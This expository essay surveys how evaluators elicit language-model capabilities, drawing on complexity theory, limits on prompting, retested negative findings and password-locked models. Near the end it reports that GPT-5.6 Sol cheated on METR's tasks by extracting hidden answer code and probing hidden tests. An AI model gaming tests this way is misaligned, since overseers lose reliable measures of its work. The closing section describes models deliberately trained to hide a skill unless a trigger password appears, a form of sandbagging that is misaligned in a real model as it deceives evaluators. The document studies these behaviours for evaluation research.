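Suppose five objects are in a row, ordered ABCDE, and a model reads a long list of instructions for rearranging them. One instruction moves the first of the leftmost three objects to the end of those three. Another does the same to the rightmost three. Carrying out the left instruction and then the right one gives BCADE and then BCDEA. Carrying them out in the opposite order gives ABDEC and then BDAEC. The order of the instructions matters, so the model cannot find the final arrangement just by counting how often each instruction occurs.

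The task is simple if the model writes down the current arrangement after each instruction, because each step then depends only on the last arrangement and the next instruction. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every step. A list of n instructions takes n steps, so a transformer can complete it with a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with n.

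Without written steps, a network can still save time by working in parallel. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one remains. Eight instructions take three rounds, 128 take seven and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, while the depth of a transformer stays the same. Circuits whose depth grows like log n form the class NC1.

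Permutations of four or fewer objects can be composed in a fixed number of rounds. For five objects, David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a method with a fixed number of rounds would put all of NC1 inside TC0. Complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The impossibility result for transformers that answer at once therefore assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

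Merrill and Sabharwal's bound leaves open how often a transformer would fail, since a circuit that errs on even one rare input has not solved the problem. He and colleagues answered this question for the 60 arrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce (A5). Under a slightly stronger form of the same assumption, they proved that no constant number of forward passes does noticeably better on long random lists than guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time.

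Their proof disguises any list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ by choosing random permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list looks completely random, but in its product every hᵢ except h₀ and hₙ cancels with its inverse, so the original product is easy to recover. A circuit that beat guessing on random lists could therefore solve every list by running on many disguised versions and comparing the results. Running them in parallel adds only a fixed amount of depth, so such a circuit would contradict the assumption.

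He and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Four-layer models that had learned to write down the running product were correct on every list of up to 128 permutations. When the experimenters replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.67% expected from guessing. A budget stated only as a number of tokens would not distinguish these cases, because filler tokens take up as much space as a real chain but carry no results from one pass to the next.

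As the theory predicts, models trained to answer without a chain of thought tracked the running product through more permutations when they had more layers. Two-layer models tracked it for only about the first 8 permutations, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110.

### What a prompt can change in a fixed model

The theorems discussed so far allow any weights. An evaluator usually has one model with fixed weights and can vary only what goes in front of the question. This can be text, called a hard prompt, or a list of trained vectors that need not correspond to any words, called a soft prompt. In prefix-tuning, a related method, trained vectors also enter the later layers.

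Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that neither prompts nor prefixes can change the ratio between the attention weights of two positions in the original text. In an attention layer, each earlier position j gets a score sⱼ, and its weight is e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of such terms over all positions. A prefix adds terms to the sum but does not change the original text's scores, so the ratio for positions j and k is still e^(sⱼ)/e^(sₖ).

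Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still counts twice as much as the second. The layer's output is then a mixture of its original output and a contribution from the prefix. Petrov and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change the attention scores.

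The ratios are exactly constant only in the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has already altered the vectors that the scores compare, so the ratios can shift indirectly. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found in experiments that longer prefixes made attention deviate more from the original model's pattern. This is compatible with the theorem, since a prefix that takes more of the total attention changes the overall pattern even where the ratios stay the same.

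Yet Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, also proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) goes further, with a proof that one transformer of finite size has a prompt for every computable function. These results seem to contradict the limits on prompting, but they are about different models and different prompts:

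- Universality: there is a transformer M such that, for every computable function f, some prompt makes M compute f.
- Limitation: for a given transformer M, there is a function f that no permitted prompt makes M compute.

The transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* was specially constructed so that the prompt determines what it computes, much as a computer's processor is designed to run any program without itself changing. The paper's proof does not show that a language model trained on ordinary text works this way.

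*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on text prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted in this way to give every possible set of answers accurately. A suitable transformer does exist if the answers have a maximum length and its designer knows the questions in advance. Yu and colleagues say their result is consistent with the universality theorems, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers.

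Part of the limit on short prompts comes from counting. At temperature zero, a model gives one answer to each input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 50,000¹⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens but 50,000²⁰ answers of twenty tokens, so for any one question, these prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those answers. *What's the Magic Word?* still found short strings that forced nearly any token from Wikipedia, because each string had to determine only one token.

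Very long prompts are limited in a different way. Yu and colleagues proved that when the prompt is much longer than the answer, the transformer gives almost the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. The answer then depends almost entirely on the prompt, so an admissible class with no maximum prompt length would include prompts that supply the answer instead of eliciting it.

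What a model has learned can also limit what prompting can achieve. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each task in its training and updates these probabilities as it reads. A prompt acts as evidence about which task is under way. No evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, so only a change to the weights can help the model with such a task. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to say which tasks start at zero.

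### The search for the best prompt

Even when a good prompt exists, finding it may be infeasible. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length brings a transformer's error on a task below a chosen level, even for a task with a single question. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method quickly finds a solution in every case, and most researchers believe that none exists.

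The proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Yu and colleagues show how to build, from any such formula, a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way of finding the best prompt would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This gives a mathematical basis for Gwern's remark that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A working prompt is itself a short proof that anyone can check, but there may be no short proof that no prompt works. Such proofs would exist in every case only if the complexity classes NP and coNP were equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. An evaluator may therefore search for a long time without success just because the search problem is hard.

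The result concerns the worst case, and transformers built to encode logical formulas are very different from chatbots. Prompt search on a particular language model may be much easier, and automated methods often find better prompts. But a developer or an attacker could deliberately make the search hard. Researchers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient search will find.

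A prompt that works on the test questions may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the difference in performance between the two, which holds for every transformer and every prompt of up to L tokens. The number of questions needed to guarantee a given limit grows in proportion to L. For prompts of up to 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 183,000 questions. Few benchmarks are close to that large. The number is so high because the guarantee covers even a transformer built so that prompts can encode the test answers. An evaluator with an ordinary model can get much better evidence by trying the chosen prompt on new questions.

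### When the class is too wide

Some theorems and experiments show the opposite problem, in which the class of allowed methods is so wide that every model seems capable. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) looked for good performance in untrained networks, whose weights are random, only by deleting connections and without changing any weights.

A large random network contained a smaller network that matched a trained one, ResNet-34, on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Malach and colleagues then proved in 2020 that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a good approximation to any given smaller network. Shen, Yao and colleagues found something similar in translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They gave a random transformer a trained table of word vectors and deleted some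 of its connections. The resulting network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

If deleting connections counts as elicitation, an untrained network has the capability to recognise dogs, translate German and do a great many other things, since different deletions give different networks. Few people would accept this. Specifying whether to keep or delete each of ten million connections takes ten million bits, more than a megabyte. The experimenters chose those bits using labelled examples of the task, so the skill came from their choice of which random weights to delete.

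The difficulty remains even when changes to the network are forbidden. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that predicts the answer to a new question by averaging the answers to known examples, with more weight on the examples closest to the new question. Because the network is untrained, its apparent knowledge of the function comes from the prompt.

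Soft prompts are lists of numbers that an ordinary user cannot type, and Hsu and Lai show that a good approximation can require long prompts or very large numbers. Limiting both prompt length and the size of the numbers would exclude many of these constructions, as would allowing only text. Their theorem is still a useful warning against admitting any input that leaves the weights unchanged. An evaluator who is unsure about a method can try it on an untrained network of the same design. If that network scores about as high, the success comes from the method rather than the model's training.

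### From theorems to a trained model

The theorems are most useful to an evaluator when they limit every possible set of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 bound applies to any language model that meets its assumptions about precision and answers in one pass, however the model was trained. The positive theorems are harder to apply to real models because they show only that some set of weights solves a problem, often in an idealised transformer. For example, the proof that polynomial-length chains of thought can solve every problem in P uses a simplified form of attention and non-standard normalisation between layers. A real model might have other weights, and training might never find the ones that solve the problem.

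Such training failures do occur. He and colleagues also tested lists from a set of 60 operations for which a fixed-depth method exists. A transformer without a chain could in principle get every such list right, but their trained models got only a quarter right on lists of 128 because training did not find the method. In another experiment, the models wrote down the running product only after every k-th permutation and failed completely for every k above one. The theorem does not explain this failure either, because a shallow circuit can easily combine k permutations at once when k is small. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that research has focused on what transformers can represent and much less on what they can learn.

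The negative theorems are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens once inputs are long enough. For any single input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that real transformers may solve short instances of the problems they list, and that their results concern exact solutions.

An evaluator can easily mistake an ordinary failure for a consequence of one of these theorems. He et al. gave open-weight Qwen3 models the five-object task, disguised as a series of rotations described in words. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% of lists of four rotations right. Without a chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length. The theorem does not explain the failure on lists of four, because it is an asymptotic result and four rotations are far too few for it to apply. Without a chain, the models also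 scored no better on two sets of operations that are easy for fixed-depth circuits, one of which requires only addition on a 60-hour clock. More likely, the models had not learned to do any of these tasks in a single pass.

Suppose instead that a model without a chain of thought gets short lists right but fails on long ones under every prompt the evaluator tries. The theorem then gives a reason to expect the same failure under other prompts that demand an immediate answer, but no reason to expect it when the model may write out its steps. The theorem also does not establish the length at which a given model should start to fail. In He and colleagues' small transformers, that length rose from about 8 to about 110 as the number of layers rose from two to eight, so a model with many more layers might handle much longer lists before depth limits it.

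## Negative findings that were tested again

A later test may succeed where an earlier one failed because evaluators used a better elicitation method, a newer model, or a changed version of the task. Only success with a better method on the same model and task shows that the original finding depended on how evaluators had tested the model.

In many well-known reversals, the later test used a newer model. Before OpenAI released GPT-3, the psychologist Gary Marcus published examples of absurd answers from its predecessor, GPT-2. In 2020 a forum user put the same questions to GPT-3, which handled them all well. That showed progress from one model to the next, but not whether GPT-2 could have answered well with a better prompt. McFadyen and colleagues recommend controlling for the token budget and the test procedure when comparing generations of models, so that a change of method isn't mistaken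 for progress.

### The disputes over GPT-3

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the 157 tests behind the article. Those counts do not give a failure rate, because the two had designed the questions to be hard and had tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game powered by a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions it answered reasonably and kept no record of them. They called the totals essentially meaningless.

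Defenders of GPT-3 blamed the prompts. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) had argued a month earlier that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". But a single success is weak evidence that a new prompt works. One forum user struggled to get GPT-3 to work out how many cookies are on four plates with two cookies each. Another wrote the question as a textbook exercise and got the right answer, eight. Someone else then tried it 20 times and mostly got four, or a list of possible answers. The attempt that finally ended in eight began with the statement that there were four cookies.

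Davis (2022) checked another proposed fix more carefully. A forum user known as rictic had claimed that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsense if prompted to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones instead. He allowed a third answer, "I don't know", for meaningful questions beyond GPT-3's knowledge, and added three examples to the prompt. He published every question he tried with this prompt.

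GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" to several easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave a substantive answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it seemed to sort the questions better than chance but not reliably. He also tried some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 still made the "yo be real" mistakes, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". The repair therefore worked only in part, and Davis's figures do not show how much it helped because he reported no run of the same questions without such an instruction.

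These tests may not all have used the same model. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports retrying prompts that had once produced nonsense. GPT-3 had earlier answered a question about a correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets by talking about corn and krill prices. When retested, it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. If OpenAI had changed the system between the two tests, they were tests of different models with the same name.

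The questions have since lost most of their value as tests. Davis and Marcus never meant them as a benchmark, but by 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander was using six of the article's prompts to argue that AI was on a clear path to human level. The prompts are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Written steps on BIG-Bench Hard

A larger and more systematic reversal came in 2022. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had compared language models with human raters. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. The earlier tests had shown the model a few solved examples and asked for the answer immediately. Suzgun and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples, so the models wrote a chain of thought before answering.

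Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, averaged 56.6% when it answered at once and 73.9% when it first wrote out its reasoning in a chain of thought. The average human rater scored 67.7%. With a chain of thought, Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks and stayed below on the other six, while Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10. The relevant comparison for elicitation is between Codex's two scores, because only the prompt differs. A gain of this kind is expected in theory, because a chain of thought lets a transformer carry out longer computations than it can in one pass.

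Newer models have since scored close to full marks on many of the tasks, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a harder replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The newer models' scores add no evidence about Codex or PaLM.

### Apple's puzzles

The most contested recent case concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of these models on four puzzles, increasing the size of each step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has three pegs and must move a stack of disks from one to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move without using tools, and most had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

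In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond a certain size each model's accuracy was close to zero. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

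Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's three objections differ considerably in strength.

Lawsen was right that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, a boat that holds three people cannot bring six or more pairs across, but the first version of the Apple paper included these puzzles and scored models as failing them. No elicitation method could have changed those scores. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models were already failing at three pairs, so the correction removes some of the evidence but not the main result.

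The objection about output limits is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000 limit, but an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early, quoting one output that gives "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping. But stopping early would leave a list that was correct as far as it went. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the failed runs contained wrong moves, the first typically at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

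Lawsen also noted that small errors add up. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ, which is about 37% for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. If "almost perfect" on 31 moves means 95% of lists correct, a model with the same error rate per move would get through the first 40 moves of any puzzle about 94% of the time. Most failures with eight disks would then come much later than move 40.

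To rule out random sampling as the cause, Shojaee and colleagues ran one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, at temperature zero. It still failed, and in two puzzles it failed sooner. With eight disks, it scored close to zero at temperature zero and 18.2% with ordinary sampling. In Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, its accuracy collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero but only at 30 with sampling. So although the paper is best known for its negative findings, it also shows the same model solving some puzzles with sampling that it failed at temperature zero. A commenter described a similar effect for GPT-3 in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, where temperature zero could lock in a wrong answer.

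Lawsen included a retest with the remaining objection. The prompt asked for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the list of moves itself. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no exact score and acknowledges running too few trials for a firm result. Of the four models in the retest, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's study.

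Even with a precise score, this retest would have changed the task as well as the method. A working program refutes the claim that the model does not know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but not the claim that it cannot reliably carry out a long procedure in text, because a computer then carries out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare tool use in these puzzles to letting a student use software in an exam on integrating by hand. They add that standard programs for the puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. Both sides may therefore be right about different capabilities, though the Apple paper's claims about barriers to reasoning in general are still much broader than a failure to write out moves.

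### A failure that persisted

Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. Critics suggested that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, in which case the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a line, and got the same result. Giving the models more attempts did not help on the hardest puzzles either.

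This is stronger evidence than a failure under another arbitrary prompt, because the method removed a specific obstacle that might have explained the earlier failure. The models still could not produce the answer even though the prompt nearly supplied it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed a different obstacle, the length of the output. They divided the Tower of Hanoi into short stages and asked the model only for the next few moves from the current position. In ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse, having trouble with as few as four disks. They made no illegal moves but often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

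The retest used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. Its single-prompt scores were approximate values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, read off Apple's charts. The retest therefore cannot show how shorter stages would have affected the models Apple tested. It does show that another reasoning model failed at a similar problem size when long output was no longer an obstacle.

On River Crossing, the same team used only solvable puzzles and got a very different result. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. These results show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, so a model that fails at one size may still solve some larger ones. They do not reverse Apple's finding about Claude or DeepSeek, because both the model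 and many of the puzzles were new.

### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 a change of harness produced one of the largest reversals on record for an unchanged model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number that people needed.

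When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses, on games that it keeps out of the public set. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort:

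| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the difference is 36 points, and when both use low effort, it is more than 80. A larger budget does not explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both harnesses.

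The adapter doesn't seem to supply the answer either, since it preserves the model's own reasoning. Human players can also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. The higher score is therefore the relevant one for judging whether Astra can solve the games, and the Standard harness under-elicited the model.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison, because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. It sees the adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it, and now reports both scores. Using the same interface for every model is a sensible way to keep comparisons consistent, but identical conditions are not always fair, as Harding and Sharadin argued about prompts.

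OpenAI had complained of this two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning. On the public games, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point in the same direction.

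Many press reports soon confused the change of model with the change of method, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%, although Sol had earned that score in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. That large difference is evidence of progress between models, but it cannot show how much of Sol's ability the Standard harness missed.

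Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the vendor's own harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If both figures came from the same games, this would be an even larger reversal than Astra's. The claim needs more caution, though, because the 99.95% may come from the public games. That would make it weaker evidence, since a developer can adjust a harness while looking at those games.

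### Larger token budgets

AISI changed how long models could keep working, rather than what they could remember, as ARC Prize had done. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular let models work far longer than usual on subsets of their private computer-security tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after using more than 10 million tokens.

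These results are a particularly clean retest because the model and the task stay the same and nobody picks the best of many prompts. The evaluators recorded how many attempts had succeeded by each point in the token budget, so an attempt that succeeded after 40 million tokens would have counted as a failure at 10 million. The number of successes can only rise or stay level as the budget grows, so the useful information is how steeply it rises.

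AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so further gains become expensive. Even so, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A determined attacker could easily afford that, so a claim about misuse based on tests that stopped at 2 or 3 million tokens would leave out methods such an attacker could use. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

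Token budgets also affect the time horizon, a common summary of what a model can do. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds with a given probability. For one recent model, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. A low budget reduces success most on the longest tasks because they tend to need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours for its simulated network attack "The Last Ones", and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

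A low token budget can understate the rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But the gains do not extend to every field. Scores plateaued on HealthBench, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest they may also plateau on some software tasks. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

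### When the model chooses its own means

In the cases so far, the evaluators chose the methods, but a model with tools can also choose some of its own, and its score then depends on which of them count. METR (2026) faced this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

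METR usually counts such runs as failures. Doing so gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

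Marking a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's capability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, since it in effect gave itself the answer, although finding the hidden code may show a real skill at breaking into systems. Discarding the run resembles the step in Harding and Sharadin's protocol that removes outputs in which the model was not trying, but here it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

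A better test would close the loopholes and run the same model again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure depends partly on the method. To judge Sol's overall level, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

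### Selection in the published record

Counting these reversals doesn't show how often negative findings are wrong, because a surprising reversal is easier to publish than a second failure. Suppose researchers retest 100 negative findings and overturn 20. If they publish 80% of the reversals but only 20% of the confirmations, readers will see 16 of each. Half of the published retests will then be reversals, even though the true share is one in five.

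Testers' interests add to the problem. OpenAI had a reason to investigate a low score for its own model, and Strands Agents promotes the idea that a harness matters. Researchers sceptical of a model can instead select for failures. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a set of tests from 2022, says its results are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". It leaves out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 gave the right answer.

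A retest can also exaggerate the gain from a better method. If the original evaluators tried one prompt and their critics tried a hundred, the critics' best score on the same questions will tend to be higher by luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of questions and measuring it on another. The ARC-AGI-3 results come fairly close to this. OpenAI reported the benefit of its two settings on the public games, and ARC Prize then found a large benefit from the same kind of settings on games outside the public set, though with a newer model. AISI's budget curves avoid the problem because they involve no search over prompts.

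Positive findings can also fail when retested. Holtzman and Tan report that early experiments with GPT-4 suggested a range of new capabilities, some of which later proved fragile. For example, the model could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with the same cipher. When one successful prompt overturns a negative finding, the new result should therefore be retested too.

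In the strongest same-model reversals here, the original method had withheld written steps, memory or time, an obstacle evaluators could identify in advance. A negative finding is best supported when the model still fails after evaluators remove the obstacles they can identify. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result has some of this support, because the models still failed when given the algorithm or extra attempts. However, the result covers only models from early 2025 that had to write out every move without tools.

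## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

When a model fails an ordinary test, the evaluator has no independent way to find out whether the capability is missing or the method was too weak. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability themselves. They take a model that can do a task and train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Then they try to elicit the capability without the trigger. Since they know how well the model does with the trigger, they can calculate how much of the planted capability each method recovers:

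recovered share = (score after elicitation − score when locked) / (score with the trigger − score when locked).

Suppose a model scores 20% without the trigger and 80% with it. A method that raises the score to 65% has recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design for testing elicitation methods. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

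Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the capability. Asking the model to translate a French word as a professional translator would is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. They don't define "reasonable" any further, and they hardly need to in their experiments, because they know that a short prompt works and that it contains no solutions.

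Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters (the models' weights) on four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the faults in incorrect programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (problems with good answers) without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU required a few hundred. They suggest that a whole program gives the model more information than the letter of a correct option, and is harder to memorise.

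One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the skill it showed afterwards. On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's answers also raised the score slightly. A stronger model could learn nothing from those answers, so the training had probably weakened the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this effect explains only a small part of the recovery from good demonstrations.

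Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others. With 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the model recovered its performance in the other areas. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one unlocked the other. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Transfer mostly persisted even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. An evaluator may therefore not need demonstrations of the exact skill under test, at least when the same training hid all the skills.

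### Where the recovery fell short

The first exception was the task of explaining faults. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on reference explanations, but it stayed well below its score with the password, however many they used. Fine-tuning it on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close to that score. They think the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. "Fine-tuning on good demonstrations" is therefore too vague to define an admissible class of methods, because the result can depend on where the demonstrations come from.

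Mediocre demonstrations had a similar effect. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. Evaluators face this situation when a model may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

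Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a correct answer, not demonstrations. In expert iteration, one version of this, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the experimenters trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a good solution.

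Fifty rounds of 640 attempts make 32,000 attempts, so a model that gets one attempt in 100,000 right has about a 73% chance of never producing a correct answer in the whole run. If that happens, all its answers tie for best, and the training reinforces wrong ones. A failure of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent unless the model succeeded at least occasionally at the start. Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, because it gave the model a better starting point.

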